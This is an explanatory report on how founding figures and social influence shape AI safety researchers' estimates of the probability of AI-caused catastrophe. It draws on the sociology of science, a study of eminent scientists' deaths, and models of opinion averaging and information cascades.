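# How Founding Figures Shape Beliefs About Risk in New Fields, and What This Means for AI Safety's Estimates of Doom

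## What is a founder effect, and what is p(doom)?

P(doom) is a person's stated probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. A founder effect, in a field of research, is the lasting influence of the first few members on what later members believe, beyond what the evidence explains. This report considers both in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI from doing serious harm. The field is young, and a handful of people set its first questions. Its members' estimates of p(doom) range from very small to near certainty.

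The term p(doom) reached a mass audience in September 2026. On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, announced his resignation and accused the leading laboratories of gambling with people's lives. His post had over 110 million views within a day or so, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on getting AI systems to pursue what people want) at Anthropic, publicly backed him. Hubinger wrote, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," and put the chance at more than 10 percent within the next decade.

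The software engineer Gold (2026) argues in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that the 10 percent figure has little basis, because nobody has observed an extinction of this kind and no established field has a record of predicting one. The journalist Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, called the figure "a hunch with a percent sign". Some of the people who give such figures agree. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, estimated 10 to 20 percent, and Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, quotes him as saying that anyone who offers such a probability is reporting a gut feeling.

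### What people are estimating

To judge whether a p(doom) is well founded, readers need to know what it is the probability of, and often they can't tell. PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values* warns that people use different definitions and often leave out the time horizon. It still puts all the values in a single column, interspersed with the risks of Russian roulette and shark attacks for comparison.

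The table below lists some well-known estimates. Dario Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive. Scott Alexander is a psychiatrist and blogger who has written about AI risk for years, and his figure comes from *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024). AIRO is a project in which AI systems do the forecasting, and the economist Harford describes it in *The problem with P(doom)* (2026). Paul Christiano is an alignment researcher, formerly at OpenAI, who published separate answers to several versions of the question in 2023.

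| Who | Figure | Outcome | Time limit | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, 2026 | over 10% | all humans killed | next decade | none stated |
| Amodei, 2025 | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | none stated | none stated |
| Alexander, 2024 | 20% | all humans destroyed | before 2100 | none stated |
| AIRO, 2026 | under 5% | about a billion people killed | by 2050 | none stated |
| Christiano, 2023 | 22% | AI takes over | none stated | people try to prevent it |
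| Christiano, 2023 | 20% | most humans die, from any cause | ten years after powerful AI | people try to prevent it |
| Christiano, 2023 | 46% | humanity's future irreversibly spoiled | ten years after powerful AI | people try to prevent it |
| Christiano, 2023 | about 50% | AI that humans built takes over | none stated | nobody tries to prevent it |

Christiano's rows all come from the same year, and a headline could have used any of them. In an interview that year, he gave a 10 to 20 percent chance of an AI takeover that leaves many or most people dead, and "50/50" odds of doom soon after AI reaches human level. The headline of TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?* used the 50 percent figure. Three years later, *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) also used it, without the breakdown that Christiano had published in the meantime. A reader who took 50 percent as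 the chance of extinction would have more than doubled Christiano's own estimate of the chance that most people die.

Vague descriptions of outcomes cause the same trouble on a smaller scale. Samuel Marks, a colleague of Hubinger's, wrote that AI could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)". The blogger and researcher Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, asked which outcomes are similarly bad. People disagree about whether to include a permanent loss of human control in which everyone survives.

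Time limits get lost even faster. Shendruk quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" correctly but a few lines later changes it to "by 2030", which is six years too early. The psychologist Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, complains that Alexander's estimates, which range from one in five to one in three, carry no dates, although the 2024 essay did give one. The limit matters a good deal, because a constant danger of 10 percent a decade would make the chance of extinction by 2100 about 54 percent, while Alexander's 20 percent before 2100, spread evenly, is about 3 percent a decade. The danger is unlikely to be constant, since most accounts tie it to the years in which AI overtakes people, but 10 percent by 2036 may well be a gloomier view than 20 percent by 2100.

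Conditions are the least visible difference. Christiano put takeover by human-built AI at 15 percent all told, against about 50 percent if nobody made any effort to stop it. In general, if D is doom and E is an effective response by governments and companies,

P(D) = P(D | E) × P(E) + P(D | not E) × P(not E).

Suppose two people agree that doom has a 90 percent chance without an effective response and a 5 percent chance with one. The first thinks such a response is 90 percent likely, so her p(doom) is 13.5 percent. The second thinks it is 30 percent likely, so his is 64.5 percent. Their disagreement is entirely about politics, but a reader who saw only the two final figures could not tell whether they disagreed about politics or about AI itself.

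### Whether the number means anything

P(doom) is a degree of belief. The probability of drawing a white ball from an urn of 400 white and 600 black balls is a frequency, because about 40 percent of the balls will be white over many draws. Alexander's 2024 essay explains the difference with coins. A fair coin has a 50 percent chance of heads. A coin that someone suspects is biased, without knowing in which direction, also has a 50 percent chance of heads for that person. So does an unknown process whose outcomes a stranger has sorted into "heads" and "tails" without saying how. The 50 percent figure gives the balance between the outcomes but doesn't show how much evidence supports it. Christiano has said that he might answer 50 percent one day, 66 the next and 33 the day after, and that readers should treat his numbers as having half a significant figure.

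The fullest case against using such numbers is *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024). They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by induction, as car insurers do from the accidents of similar drivers, or by deduction from a trusted model. Induction needs a reference class of similar past events, and human extinction by AI has none. The proposed stand-ins, such as animal extinctions or the industrial revolution, have little bearing on whether people will lose control of a superintelligent machine. Deduction works for asteroids, because thousands of small impacts and some physics allow an extrapolation to large ones, but no comparable model exists for AI. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore call these probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers", since they rest only on personal judgement.

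They think a forecaster's record on other questions can't show that the judgement is reliable, and offer a thought experiment. Forecaster F always knows the true probability of an event. Forecaster G does too, but never gives a probability below 1 percent, so G exaggerates every rare danger, some of them enormously. If the two forecast different sets of events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, F would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts to have a 95 percent chance of outscoring G under one standard scoring rule, and about a trillion under another. These numbers are so high largely because the events differ. If both forecasters answered the same questions, something like a hundred thousand would be enough. That is still far beyond any human record, so a forecaster could habitually overrate very unlikely disasters and still have an excellent score.

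Their conclusion is narrower than the title suggests. They don't mind such forecasts as research or as an aid to private decisions. They object to governments using them to justify restrictions on citizens, because governments owe citizens a reason for those restrictions and a guess is a weak one.

Another worry is that quoting a p(doom) figure makes it seem more authoritative than it is. Valentine (2026) argues this in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, posted on LessWrong, a forum where people routinely discuss p(doom). Most everyday probabilities, such as rain forecasts and surgery odds, come from a tested procedure, so people assume that an expert's 20 percent does too. Valentine compares this to a financial adviser who tells a client that the chance of ruin is 0.05 percent and later admits to having guessed. The client would be angry,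 even if the adviser explained that probabilities are subjective.

Alexander replies that using words instead of numbers is worse. If engineers call a crewed landing on Mars by 2050 "unlikely," they could mean a 5 percent chance or a 25 percent chance, and a space agency might act differently on each. Two people can agree on the word while holding views that should lead them to opposite decisions. Christiano has since given an example. In September 2026, Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) quoted him on a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. The phrase is alarming, but readers can't tell from it how far he has moved from his 22 percent estimate.

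Deciding whether to take a precaution also requires a probability, even if nobody writes it down. If a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss L that has probability p, it's worth buying when p × L is greater than C. A government that turns it down has acted as though p were smaller than C/L. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) reasons this way when he says that cutting the risk by a tenth of a percentage point would save over eight million lives in expectation.

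Neither reply addresses track records, which are the main point of disagreement between the two sides. Alexander points out that good forecasters are well calibrated on elections and impeachments (about 17 percent of the things they call 17 percent likely happen), and he sees AI as a harder case of the same kind. Narayanan and Kapoor see no reason for the skill to carry over. On present evidence their argument is stronger, because nobody has scored a forecast of human extinction. Alexander seems right that declining to state a probability doesn't remove the guess. A stated p(doom) is useful for learning what a person believes if they also specify the outcome, the deadline and the conditions. As evidence about the world, it is only as good as the reasoning behind it, so it is important to know whose reasoning that was.

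### Founders, and what they pass on

A founding figure is a person whose early work, teaching, organising or funding set the questions and assumptions of a new field. The idea that such people have a lasting influence is named after the founder effect in population genetics, which Ernst Mayr introduced in 1942. Suppose a rare variant makes up 1 percent of the copies of a gene in a large population, and ten people leave to settle an island, carrying twenty copies between them. There is about an 82 percent chance that none of those copies is the variant. If one is, the variant starts at 5 percent of the island's gene pool, and it can stay common for generations even if it doesn't benefit the islanders. The Amish of Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, have an unusually high rate of one rare form of dwarfism, which geneticists trace to a couple who arrived in the eighteenth century.

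An opinion can become common in a similar way. Half the people who start a field may hold a view that only one person in a hundred shares, and newcomers then encounter it as the normal starting point. But a researcher can examine an assumption and drop it, which an islander can't do with a gene. Ideas also spread between people who share no teachers. Chance also plays a smaller part in who the founders are, since people rarely start a field about a danger unless it already worries them. So a resemblance between founders and later members isn't enough to show a founder effect. If the later members checked the founders' arguments and found them sound, evidence explains the agreement.

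Researchers pass on beliefs partly through an invisible college, an informal network whose members exchange ideas directly and steer a specialty without a formal institution. In October 2013, Amodei, who did not yet work in technology, debated strategy with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and very pessimistic writer on AI risk, and a few others, in a discussion whose record runs to 62 pages. An intellectual lineage is the longer chain of teachers, mentors, texts and employers through which a person acquired their assumptions. Gowers is unusually candid about part of his. At a conference dinner, a colleague who had moved into AI safety gave him a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. He finished it within 24 hours, and his essay repeats many of its arguments for readers who haven't read it.

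Deference means adopting another person's estimate, or shifting towards it, because of who holds it. An independent impression is the estimate a person would give from their own reasoning, before adjusting for what others think. A newcomer whose independent impression is 5 percent, and who gives equal weight to a respected founder's 50 percent, will report 27.5 percent. That may be sensible, but anyone who hears both figures and takes them for separate opinions will count the founder's view twice, once directly and once through the newcomer. Alexander's 2024 essay defends citing a prominent scientist's p(doom) as a pointer to the arguments that convinced him, much as people cite climatologists on warming. That works to the extent that the scientist was convinced by arguments and wasn't deferring to someone else. Christiano advised readers against deferring even to his 15 percent estimate,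 the only one of his figures closely related to his job.

People can't always tell which kind of estimate they hold. Gowers says he finds it hard to separate what he has read from what he worked out himself.

### Why members of a field agree

Suppose ten researchers at one institute all put the risk near 20 percent. They may have seen the same evidence and independently reached the same conclusion. They may have influenced one another, so that all ten adopted one early estimate. Or people who already put the risk at about 20 percent may have applied for the jobs, while those who put it at 1 percent worked elsewhere. Social scientists call this last possibility a selection effect: a difference between groups that arises because people with certain beliefs are more likely to join a group or answer a survey.

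Narayanan and Kapoor use all three to explain why estimates might be too high. Selection occurs because a belief that AI can change the world is one of the main reasons people become AI researchers. Colleagues then reinforce the belief, and they say a high p(doom) has become a sign of commitment in the safety community. They also think evidence is so scarce that little can change the opinions people arrive with. They wrote that in 2024, and researchers have gained more evidence since, including an AI-powered break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Their account of selection and reinforcement is plausible, but they don't measure either.

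More than one of these explanations can apply to the same person. A student might read a founder's book, find that its argument fits the latest experiments, take a job at a laboratory because of it, and become more confident after talking with colleagues who did the same. Evidence, influence and selection would all have shaped the student's p(doom), but an interviewer who asks only for the number won't learn about any of them.

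Arguments from agreement therefore tend to prove less than they seem to. Alexander's 2026 essay disputes the charge that AI companies invent the danger to sell their products. He observes that researchers without company ties are just as worried, and that Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, years before he had a company. This is strong evidence against the charge. But it leaves open whether the worried people reached their views separately, and the 2013 document shows some of them discussing the danger with one another before most of the field existed. Counting how many people agree can't settle this, because shared evidence, mutual influence and selective joining would all produce the same cluster of numbers. Telling these causes apart requires other facts, such as what each person believed before joining and before hearing others' views.

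## How do founders come to shape what a field believes?

Since the early 1960s, sociologists have studied how a few people come to steer a research specialty, mostly in fields that had nothing to do with danger. A founder can influence later members through conversation, students, the extra attention a famous name attracts, and money and jobs. Sociologists know more about how these routes affect researchers' choice of topics than about how they affect researchers' beliefs.

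### Who talks to whom

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price described invisible colleges in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963). He thought science had grown too large for anyone to follow through journals, so active researchers formed groups small enough to hold together through personal contact, with up to about a hundred members. They sent each other drafts before publication and kept meeting at the same research centres and summer schools. Harvey's *Social Research Glossary* (2012) quotes Price's claim that after a few years of this "everybody who is anybody has worked with everybody else in the same category."

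Price then formed a small college of his own by inviting several people who were starting to study the subject to a meeting in his office at Yale. They included Diana Crane and Nicholas Mullins, who both went on to write influential early work on it. Crane (1989), in *How Scientists Communicate*, recalled that they began with the basic question of whether scientists in a research area talked to each other or just read each other's papers.

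Crane's book *Invisible Colleges* (1972) covered 102 mathematicians who worked on finite groups and 221 rural sociologists who studied how farmers take up new methods. She combined publication records with questionnaires about whom each person worked with and learned from. In rural sociology, she found that ties to the most productive scientists connected the less productive ones in a single large network. She concluded that a few people in each area had recruited and influenced many of the others. She also suggested that agreement on an area's basic assumptions might start with this small group and spread to everyone else.

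That suggestion comes close to describing a founder effect, but Crane's data show only who was in contact with whom, not whether anyone changed their mind. The sociologists also named people outside their area as often as people inside it, so they weren't cut off from other views. Crane thought this openness separated an invisible college from a "school", whose members accept a leader's ideas uncritically and may start their own journal to avoid outside referees. She saw some features of a school among the followers of the psychologist B. F. Skinner.

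*La diffusion des innovations scientifiques* (Crane-Hervé and Lécuyer, 1969), a French article reporting Crane's research, analysed every publication over 25 years in one research area in sociology. About a third of the area's new ideas appeared when only 5 percent of its eventual authors had published. The most widely used ideas seem to have spread by personal influence, and an idea needed the backing of highly visible scientists to spread this way. During the last decade of the period, researchers produced and took up fewer new ideas, which Crane read as a sign of growing resistance.

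Both findings have less troubling explanations. People who arrive early get the easiest problems, so they would produce a large share of the ideas even if nobody deferred to them. The later decline may have had more to do with money. *The Origins and Development of the Diffusion of Innovations Paradigm* (Valente and Rogers, 1995) traces the study of how farmers adopt new methods, which is probably the area Crane analysed. Bryce Ryan and Neal Gross, two sociologists at Iowa State University, set the area's basic approach, and an invisible college of midwestern researchers adopted it in the 1950s and 1960s. Valente and Rogers say that rural sociologists lost interest by the late 1960s because American farms were producing too much food, which left little support for such studies, and because most of the interesting questions seemed settled.

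*Beyond Invisible Colleges* (Chubin, 1985) reports that the sociologist Warren Hagstrom also criticized Crane for writing little about the ideas her scientists held. He added that the growth curves she relied on fitted her data no better than simpler ones. Crane later called her model "highly speculative" and her data "very limited", though she thought that most later studies had supported the model. Her work is good evidence that small specialties have central people who connect many of the others, but much weaker evidence that those people determine what everyone else thinks.

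### Students, credit and money

*Coherent Social Groups in Scientific Change* (Griffith and Mullins, 1972) reports that unusually close-knit groups of scientists tend to grow around an intellectual leader, who decides which problems matter and what a good answer looks like, and an organisational leader, who finds the jobs, money and meeting places. Sometimes one person fills both roles, as Max Delbrück, a physicist who turned to biology, did for researchers studying phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. In the 1940s he persuaded them to concentrate on the same few phages so they could compare results, and he started a summer course to train newcomers.

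Mullins later described the stages by which such a group grows. According to Harvey's summary in Quality Research International's *Social Research Glossary*, a loose network becomes a cluster at one institution, with its own culture and students. If the students do well, they take posts elsewhere and the cluster becomes a specialty. By then, people who have never met the leader are learning the leader's assumptions from the cluster's former students. Most groups never become specialties, and scholars mostly write about the ones that do. This makes the histories harder to interpret, because strong leaders may have been just as common in the groups that failed.

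Fame gives founders a further advantage. In *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), the sociologist Robert Merton named the tendency of well-known scientists to receive more credit than unknown ones for comparable work. He relied mainly on interviews that his colleague Harriet Zuckerman had conducted with Nobel laureates. One physicist recalled being irritated early in his career when famous people got the credit for things he had also worked out, and he suspected that he was now getting credit for other people's ideas. Merton found such testimony persuasive because the laureates were describing a bias in their own favour.

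Merton then proposed that the same bias affects what scientists read. Surveys suggested that about half the research reports in leading psychology journals were each read by no more than 1 percent of psychologists in their first couple of months. With so much to read, Merton suggested, scientists look for names they know. One laureate worried that nobody would read a student's paper if he left his own name off, and that the student would get too little credit if he put it on. Merton's data for this hypothesis were indirect. They showed that physicists with more prestigious awards were better known to other physicists, but not that any particular paper had more readers because of its author.

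If he was right, the effect should be weak when a field is very young, since a newcomer can read all thirty papers. It should get stronger as the literature grows, and by then the founders are the familiar names. A founder's rough early guess about a danger could reach far more people than a careful later estimate by someone unknown.

*A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements* (Frickel and Gross, 2005) treats the rise of a new approach as something like a social movement. Frickel and Gross argue that a movement is more likely to begin when high-status people are unhappy with the prevailing ideas. It is more likely to succeed if it has access to funding, jobs and prestige, and places where members can spend time with potential recruits. Its members also have to present their ideas in terms that matter to the people they want to win over.

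*Scott Frickel on intellectual movements* (Muehlhauser, 2014) is an interview about the theory between Frickel and the head of an early AI safety institute. Frickel said that good new ideas are necessary, but that the winning ones also have champions who build alliances. His example was climate science, where researchers had good data but still had to organise against a well-organised opposition. So an outsider can learn very little about whether a group is right from its skill at recruiting and raising money.

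Frickel and Gross presented their claims as a starting point, and Frickel told Muehlhauser that the case studies behind such work can't establish general rules. One of the claims implies that leaders who think a danger is small may struggle to build a field around it, because the size of the danger is part of what attracts recruits and donors.

### What happens when a leading scientist dies

None of this work shows what a field would have looked like without its leading figures. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) came closer in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* by studying eminent life scientists who died while still active. The title comes from the physicist Max Planck, who wrote that a new scientific truth wins when its opponents die and a new generation grows up with it.

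The study began with 12,935 elite researchers, about 5 percent of the relevant workforce, chosen for their funding, citations, patents, prizes or membership of national academies. Of these, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still publishing or holding grants, at an average age of 61. About half died after a long illness and 41 percent died suddenly.

The economists defined these stars' subfields by taking each paper on which the star was the senior author in the last five years of life and using software to find related papers. The software matched titles, abstracts and subject keywords, ignoring who had cited or worked with whom. This gave 3,076 subfields. For comparison, they found 31,142 subfields in the same way, starting from papers by stars who were still alive. Each of these papers was in the same journal and year as a paper by a star who had died, had similar numbers of authors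 and citations, and was by someone of similar age. For example, one subfield of Ira Herskowitz, a yeast biologist who died in 2003, consists of 72 papers related to his 1998 article in *Science* on how yeast forms spores. One of its comparisons starts from an article on hepatitis C in *Science* that year.

They then estimated how the number of papers changed after a death, using a model of the form

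expected papers per year = exp(b₁ × After + b₂ × After × Lost + controls).

"After" equals 1 in the years following the death, and each comparison subfield uses the death date of the star it is matched to. "Lost" equals 1 only if the subfield's own star died. The controls account for lasting differences between subfields, and for subfield age and calendar year, so b₂ is the effect of losing the star. For people who had never written a paper with the star, b₂ was 0.082, a rise of 8.6 percent (e^0.082 ≈ 1.086).

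Papers by the star's former collaborators fell by 20.7 percent. Collaborators had written only about 11 percent of the papers to begin with, so the total still rose by 5.2 percent, though that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. These figures exclude the star's own papers. Both the rise and the fall grew larger over the following years.

The extra papers by non-collaborators were unusually influential. The number of non-collaborators' papers in the top 1 percent for citations, among all biomedical papers of the same year, rose by about 38 percent, and the number in the next 4 percent rose by about 26 percent. The number in the bottom quarter didn't increase. Most of the growth came from people who had done little or no work in the subfield before. They wrote about its central topics but drew on newer research from elsewhere. The increase was larger among papers that didn't cite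 the star.

These newcomers worked in the subfield instead of another one and didn't write more papers overall, so the deaths changed the direction of research more than its volume.

### Did the stars keep rivals out?

Few of the stars were in a position to block their rivals. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that review grants for the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of this research, and another three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders didn't want to challenge someone so prominent. Outsiders' papers rose by about 13 percent where the star had more citations than the median star, and by under 4 percent where the star had fewer.

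They also looked for barriers that remained after a star's death. The table shows the increase in papers by non-collaborators in the subfields of the more cited stars, with those subfields split at the median of each measure.

| Barrier | Measure | Increase where the measure is low | Increase where it is high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intellectual | how closely the subfield's papers resemble each other | 22% | 7% |
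| Intellectual | share of references to papers within the subfield | 17% | 10% |
| Social | how tightly knit the network of co-authors is | 14% | 7% |
| Resources | editorials by the star's collaborators, a sign of editorial posts | 16% | 9% |
| Resources | number of the star's collaborators on NIH grant panels | 14% | −8% |
| Resources | collaborators' share of the subfield's NIH funding | 19% | 9% |

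On all six measures, more outsiders arrived where the barrier was lower. That consistency is suggestive, but many of the individual differences could be due to chance, and the −8 percent rests on a small group of subfields. Subfields with powerful collaborators may also differ from others in ways nobody measured. The table is therefore weaker evidence than the main result, which compares subfields that happened to lose a star with subfields that didn't.

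Outsiders might have stayed away simply because they saw little left to add. If a brilliant and productive scientist is already answering the best questions in a subfield, a sensible newcomer works on something else. This would also explain why the most eminent stars made the most difference. It fits less well with the finding that the increase was largest where the star's work had been losing momentum in the years before death, since those subfields should already have had room for newcomers. The success of the newcomers' papers also suggests that there was plenty left to do, although outsiders may not have known it.

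Some of the increase may have come from resources that the death freed up. Afterwards, former collaborators' work drew on about 23 percent fewer NIH grants, while other people's drew on about 12 percent more. Undark's *Do the Deaths of Top Scientists Make Way for New Growth?* raises the possibility that journal editors also accepted more work from outsiders once the star's circle was submitting less. In the same article, the philosopher Kevin Zollman suggests that scientists have more ideas than time, and may drop one if persuading a close-knit field to accept it looks hard.

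Azoulay and colleagues didn't ask the newcomers why they came. Their evidence suggests that reluctance to compete with a famous name is a more likely explanation than deliberate blocking, and probably a more important one than a lack of open questions. In a 2015 working paper, they wrote that stars tend to keep their position "a bit too long". In the published version, they were more cautious and called the effect on society ambiguous, since the deaths don't reveal how much the stars had contributed over their whole careers.

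The study also counts papers, which doesn't show whether people agreed with the star. Azoulay told Undark that he didn't know whether the newcomers were rejecting the star's ideas, and a separate test found little sign that their papers had overturned earlier work. Nobody in the study was estimating a risk. But in a field that studies a danger, a founder whose fame discouraged doubters from joining would create a selection effect without persuading anyone.

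*The Constraining Influence of the Revolutionary* (Young and Weimer, 2021) suggests that a person who transforms a field can later restrict it by dominating it, and discusses Darwin, Freud and Chomsky. These cases are closer to the founding of a field than most of the 452 deaths are, but we can't tell from a few famous examples how often this happens.

### Why new fields are more exposed

The subfields in the Azoulay study were small, averaging about 76 papers each when the star died. But they belonged to a discipline with more than 200,000 faculty members at American medical schools and teaching hospitals alone, many of whom already had the skills to move into a neighbouring subfield. A new field has few neighbours of this kind, so if its founders leave or lose interest, there may be nobody ready to come in with different ideas.

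A new field also has very few members. In a specialty that will eventually have 200 authors, the first 5 percent are ten people, and one persuasive person can easily talk at length with all of them. Newcomers have no textbook in which someone has compared the founders' views with their critics' and dropped the claims that failed. They learn from the founders and their essays, and pick up the founders' assumptions along with their methods.

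Peer review is also a weaker check in a new field. Almost anyone qualified to referee a paper will know the author or have learned from the same people, while a referee from an older discipline may not know the arguments well enough to find the weak point. The field can become what Crane called a school without anyone intending it.

Funding is often even more concentrated. The life scientists in the study also got most of their money from one agency, NIH, but its many panels draw their members from across a large profession. A new field may depend on one or two donors whom a founder persuaded to take an interest. Even if these donors are open-minded, a capable researcher who thinks the founders have exaggerated the danger is less likely to get a grant, and more likely to work on something else, when the donors ask the founders whom to support.

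Founders of new fields have less power than established stars in some ways. They often have no prizes or professorships to offer, and most scientists can safely ignore them. Some control at the start may also be useful. Azoulay and colleagues point out that shared assumptions let people in a young field build on each other's work, and that the prospect of shaping a field may encourage people to risk starting one. Crane also thought some closure was necessary for knowledge to accumulate.

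That argument applies better to methods than to estimates of danger. When Delbrück persuaded his colleagues to study the same few viruses, they could find out within months whether the choice was good. But if the founders of a field agree on the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened, their successors may work with that number for decades before anything tests it.

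## When does relying on a few people make a group wrong?

When a field adopts its founder's estimate of a danger, whether it would have done better by listening to more people depends on how much more the founder knows than the others and on who listens to whom. Since the 1970s, statisticians, economists and philosophers have studied this question with mathematical models. The models are crude, but they show how sensible people who collectively have good information can still settle on a wrong answer.

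### Repeated averaging

In 1974 the statistician Morris DeGroot proposed a model of how a group comes to agree. Each member starts with an estimate, such as the probability of a disaster. In every round, each member replaces their estimate with a weighted average of the estimates they listen to, usually including their own. Each member's weights add up to 1 and stay the same from round to round.

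Suppose a founder gives a weight of 0.8 to her own estimate and 0.05 to that of each of four followers. Each follower gives 0.5 to his own estimate and 0.5 to the founder's. Her estimate starts at 50 percent, and each of theirs starts at 5 percent. After one round, hers is 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 5 = 41 percent, and each follower's is 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 50 = 27.5 percent.

| Round | Founder | Each follower |
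|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 5% |
| 1 | 41% | 27.5% |
| 2 | 38.3% | 34.3% |
| 3 | 37.5% | 36.3% |
| Eventually | 37.1% | 37.1% |

The group settles near 37 percent, although the plain average of the starting estimates was 14 percent.

The final figure is a weighted average of the starting estimates, and each member's share in it is their influence weight. A person's influence comes from the people who listen to them, and it counts for more if those listeners are influential themselves. If the founder's influence weight is s, the followers have 1 − s between them. She gives 0.8 to herself and they each give her 0.5, so

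s = 0.8s + 0.5(1 − s),

which makes s equal to 5/7. Each follower has 1/14.

More generally, if each follower gives the founder a weight of w, and she gives the followers a weight of d between them, her influence is w/(w + d). It depends on how much weight each follower gives her compared with how much she gives them all, and not on how many followers she has. With 4,000 followers sharing her 0.2, she would still have 5/7 of the influence. Her influence would also be 5/7 if each follower gave her only 0.05 and she gave them 0.02 between them, although about half the original gap would remain after ten rounds. If she instead gave her original followers 0.5 between them, her influence would fall to a half and the group would settle at 27.5 percent.

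Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, proved that a large group of such averagers reaches the truth if and only if the influence of its most influential member shrinks towards zero as the group grows. They assumed that the starting estimates are independent and scattered around the true value, so that a plain average of enough of them would be almost exactly right. In the example above, the founder's own error enters the result with a weight of 5/7, and adding followers does not reduce that weight.

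Influence can also travel through intermediaries. In another of Golub and Jackson's examples, people stand in a line, and each gives most of their weight to the person ahead and the rest to the person behind. The first person gives most of her weight to herself. If "most" means 80 percent and the line is long, she has about 75 percent of the influence, though only one other person listens to her directly. Someone far down an intellectual lineage like this might hold the founder's estimate without ever having heard of the founder.

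In this model, a group can agree quickly whether or not it is accurate. If all members give each other equal weight, they agree after one round, and a large group will be close to the truth. They also agree after one round if they all copy one person, but then the group is only as accurate as that person's initial belief.

The theorem generously assumes that people's first estimates are right on average. If everyone in a field starts with an estimate that is too high, perhaps because only worried people joined, averaging can't bring the group down to the truth, however evenly the members share their attention. The theorem also assumes that the weight people give each other's views stays fixed. This is unrealistic, since people can stop listening to someone who keeps being wrong, once they find out about the mistakes.

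### Counting one opinion many times

The followers in the first example count the founder's original opinion of 50 percent twice. When she reports 41 percent after the first round, 40 of those points come from that opinion and one comes from theirs, but they average in the 41 percent as if it were new information. *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions* (DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel, 2003) calls this failure to allow for repetition "persuasion bias" and shows that it makes a person's influence depend on how well connected they are as well as how accurate.

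A newcomer to a field can make the same mistake without meeting the founder. If she reads a number in the founder's essay, then hears it from her supervisor, a colleague and a podcast host who all took it from that essay, she has encountered one person's opinion four times.

People don't always average opinions as mechanically as DeGroot's model requires. *Influential listeners* (Corazzini, Pavesi and colleagues, 2012) reports an experiment on small networks in which a person's influence depended on listening to many others as well as on having many listeners. In DeGroot's model, listening to more people makes a person less influential, as it did for the founder. The participants may have given extra credit to people who had heard many opinions, which would be sensible. If so, a founder who consults widely would gain influence, and her estimate would also reflect the opinions of the people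 she consulted.

In DeGroot's model, everyone starts talking at once, but people join a research field over many years. *Network Structure and Naive Sequential Learning (2017)* finds that when naive learners act one after another, the early ones have undue influence on the eventual consensus. In that setting, a founder has more influence just from arriving first.

### Following other people's choices

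Even people who reason perfectly can go wrong if they see what others chose but not what the others knew. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) gives an example with two restaurants, A and B. A hundred people know that A has a 51 percent chance of being better. Each also has a private clue, and all the clues are equally reliable. Ninety-nine clues favour B, but the person whose clue favours A chooses first and goes to A. The second person can tell that the first had a clue for A. His own clue for B cancels it out, so he relies on the 51 percent and also goes to A. He would have chosen A whatever his clue, so the third person learns nothing from his choice and is in the same position as he was. All hundred end up in A, although together they had overwhelming evidence for B.

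Economists call this an information cascade. It begins when a person's best choice no longer depends on their own information, and from then on later people learn nothing from each new choice. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) analysed a version in which people decide in turn whether to adopt something equally likely to be good or bad. Suppose each person's private clue is right 60 percent of the time.

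Ann goes first and follows her clue. If Bob's clue agrees with her choice, he copies her, and if it disagrees, the two clues cancel and he tosses a coin. Suppose both adopt and Carol's clue is unfavourable. She knows that Ann had a favourable clue and that Bob probably did. Weighing these against her own, she puts the chance that the thing is good at 53 percent, so she adopts. Dan, who comes next, realises that Carol would have adopted whatever her clue was, so he learns nothing from her choice. He has only Ann's and Bob's choices and his own clue to go on, as Carol did, so he adopts too, and so does everyone after him.

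If Ann and Bob make different choices, their clues cancel and Carol starts afresh. Sooner or later, though, a cascade begins. If each clue is right with probability p, the chance that the cascade is the correct one is

p(p + 1) / [2(1 − p + p²)].

With p = 0.6 this is about 63 percent, hardly better than the 60 percent each person could manage alone. If a hundred people had shared their clues and gone with the majority, they would have been right about 98 percent of the time.

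A slightly better-informed leader makes matters worse. If Ann's clue is right 61 percent of the time and everyone knows it, Bob should copy her even when his own clue disagrees, and so should everyone else. Every choice then depends on Ann's clue, so people late in the line are right 61 percent of the time instead of 63. They gain from her expertise only if her clue is more than about 63 percent reliable. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) mentions an ancient remedy. According to the Talmud, judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority, so the junior judges had to commit before they knew the senior judges' views.

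People who trust themselves too much can also help the group. If Bob overrates his own clue, he follows it instead of tossing a coin when it conflicts with Ann's choice, so Carol can tell from his choice what his clue was.

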